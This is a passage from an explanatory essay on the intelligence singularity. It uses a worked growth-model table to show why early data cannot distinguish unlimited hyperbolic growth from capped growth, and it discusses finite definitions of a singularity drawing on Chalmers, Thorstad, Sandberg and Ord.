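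The same commenter found an error in the paper's figures for progress in software for linear programming, a type of optimisation problem. The corrected 90% range for the returns to research effort is 0.82 to 2.42. Growth accelerates towards a singularity when this number is above 1, so the estimate leaves open whether that would happen.

### Why early data can't decide

Even excellent data would leave the question open until very late. Suppose that a quantity A starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year. With time measured in units of ten years, compare three equations:

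- **No limit:** dA/dt = A²
- **Ceiling on A of one million:** dA/dt = A²(1 − A/10⁶)
- **Ceiling on the growth rate:** dA/dt = A²/(1 + A/10⁶), so that A can never double in less than about 3.6 minutes

Without a limit, A becomes infinite after exactly ten years.

| Time | No limit | Ceiling on A | Ceiling on growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 36.5 days before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
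| 3.65 days before | 1,000 | 993 | 993 |
| 8.8 hours before | 10,000 | about 9,160 | about 9,160 |
| On the date | infinite | about 87,000 | about 88,000 |
| Two hours after | – | just under 1 million | about 8 billion |

For more than 99.9% of the ten years, the three curves are within 1% of one another. The two limited curves are still almost identical on the date, then separate within two hours. A lower ceiling would have a visible effect sooner. With a ceiling of 100, for example, A would already be 18% below the unlimited curve a year before the date.

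Real measurements are much rougher than this, and many dates fitted Johansen and Sornette's data almost equally well. For population, a singularity in 2050 fitted the recent figures better than one in 2030 but the early figures worse. Johansen and Sornette note that random errors of a limited size become negligible as a quantity approaches infinity, so the clearest evidence would come just before the predicted date.

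The same problem affects arguments on both sides. Chalmers supported his claim that more intelligent designers make proportionately better machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a small difference in ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and can't show that such returns will last. A period of diminishing returns can't show that returns will always diminish either, because the blow-up condition depends on every level of capability, not just those measured so far.

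### Finite versions of the two definitions

The finite counterpart of a singularity is a change of regime. A quantity follows a curve that would reach infinity at some date t*, and this curve fits it better than simpler ones do. The quantity then has to leave the curve before t*. People can check this afterwards with only finite measurements. World population, for example, followed a hyperbola for centuries and left it around 1970.

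A change of regime doesn't have to be dramatic, and it can go in any direction. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera in which population, technology and natural resources affect one another. Growth starts out hyperbolic. If resources run out, population levels off and probably declines. If recycling or steady consumption per person protects resources in time, hyperbolic growth continues for a while. If population becomes very large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential. Nothing in the model reaches infinity, but growth can switch from one kind to another very quickly. Growth must therefore change in some way by the date t*, but we can't tell from t* what the change will be.

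If intelligence stays finite, an intelligence singularity can instead mean intelligence far beyond human understanding. Chalmers uses this kind of definition when he describes a rapid rise to intelligence "of far greater than human levels". It doesn't require an unlimited scale, but it still requires some way to judge how far above people a machine is. One possible test is whether the machine produces correct work that no person could follow, even with a good explanation and years of study.

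Universal intelligence has a maximum, but we can't infer from this how far machines could surpass people. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, might fail to predict chaotic systems, and could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage. He criticises writers who tacitly assume that an explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence, and therefore describe the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. An explosion might stop well below those limits, and different explosions might stop at different levels.

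Sandberg thought that modelling an intelligence explosion might be both the most important and the hardest problem in the study of singularities. Unlike a model of population, such a model seems to require an understanding of superhuman minds, or at least some limit on what they can do and how fast they can improve.

Either finite version can occur without the other. Population growth stopped being hyperbolic without anyone becoming more intelligent. Machines could become a thousand times as capable as people, on some agreed scale, through ten doublings of equal length. That might put them far beyond human understanding without any change in the pattern of growth.
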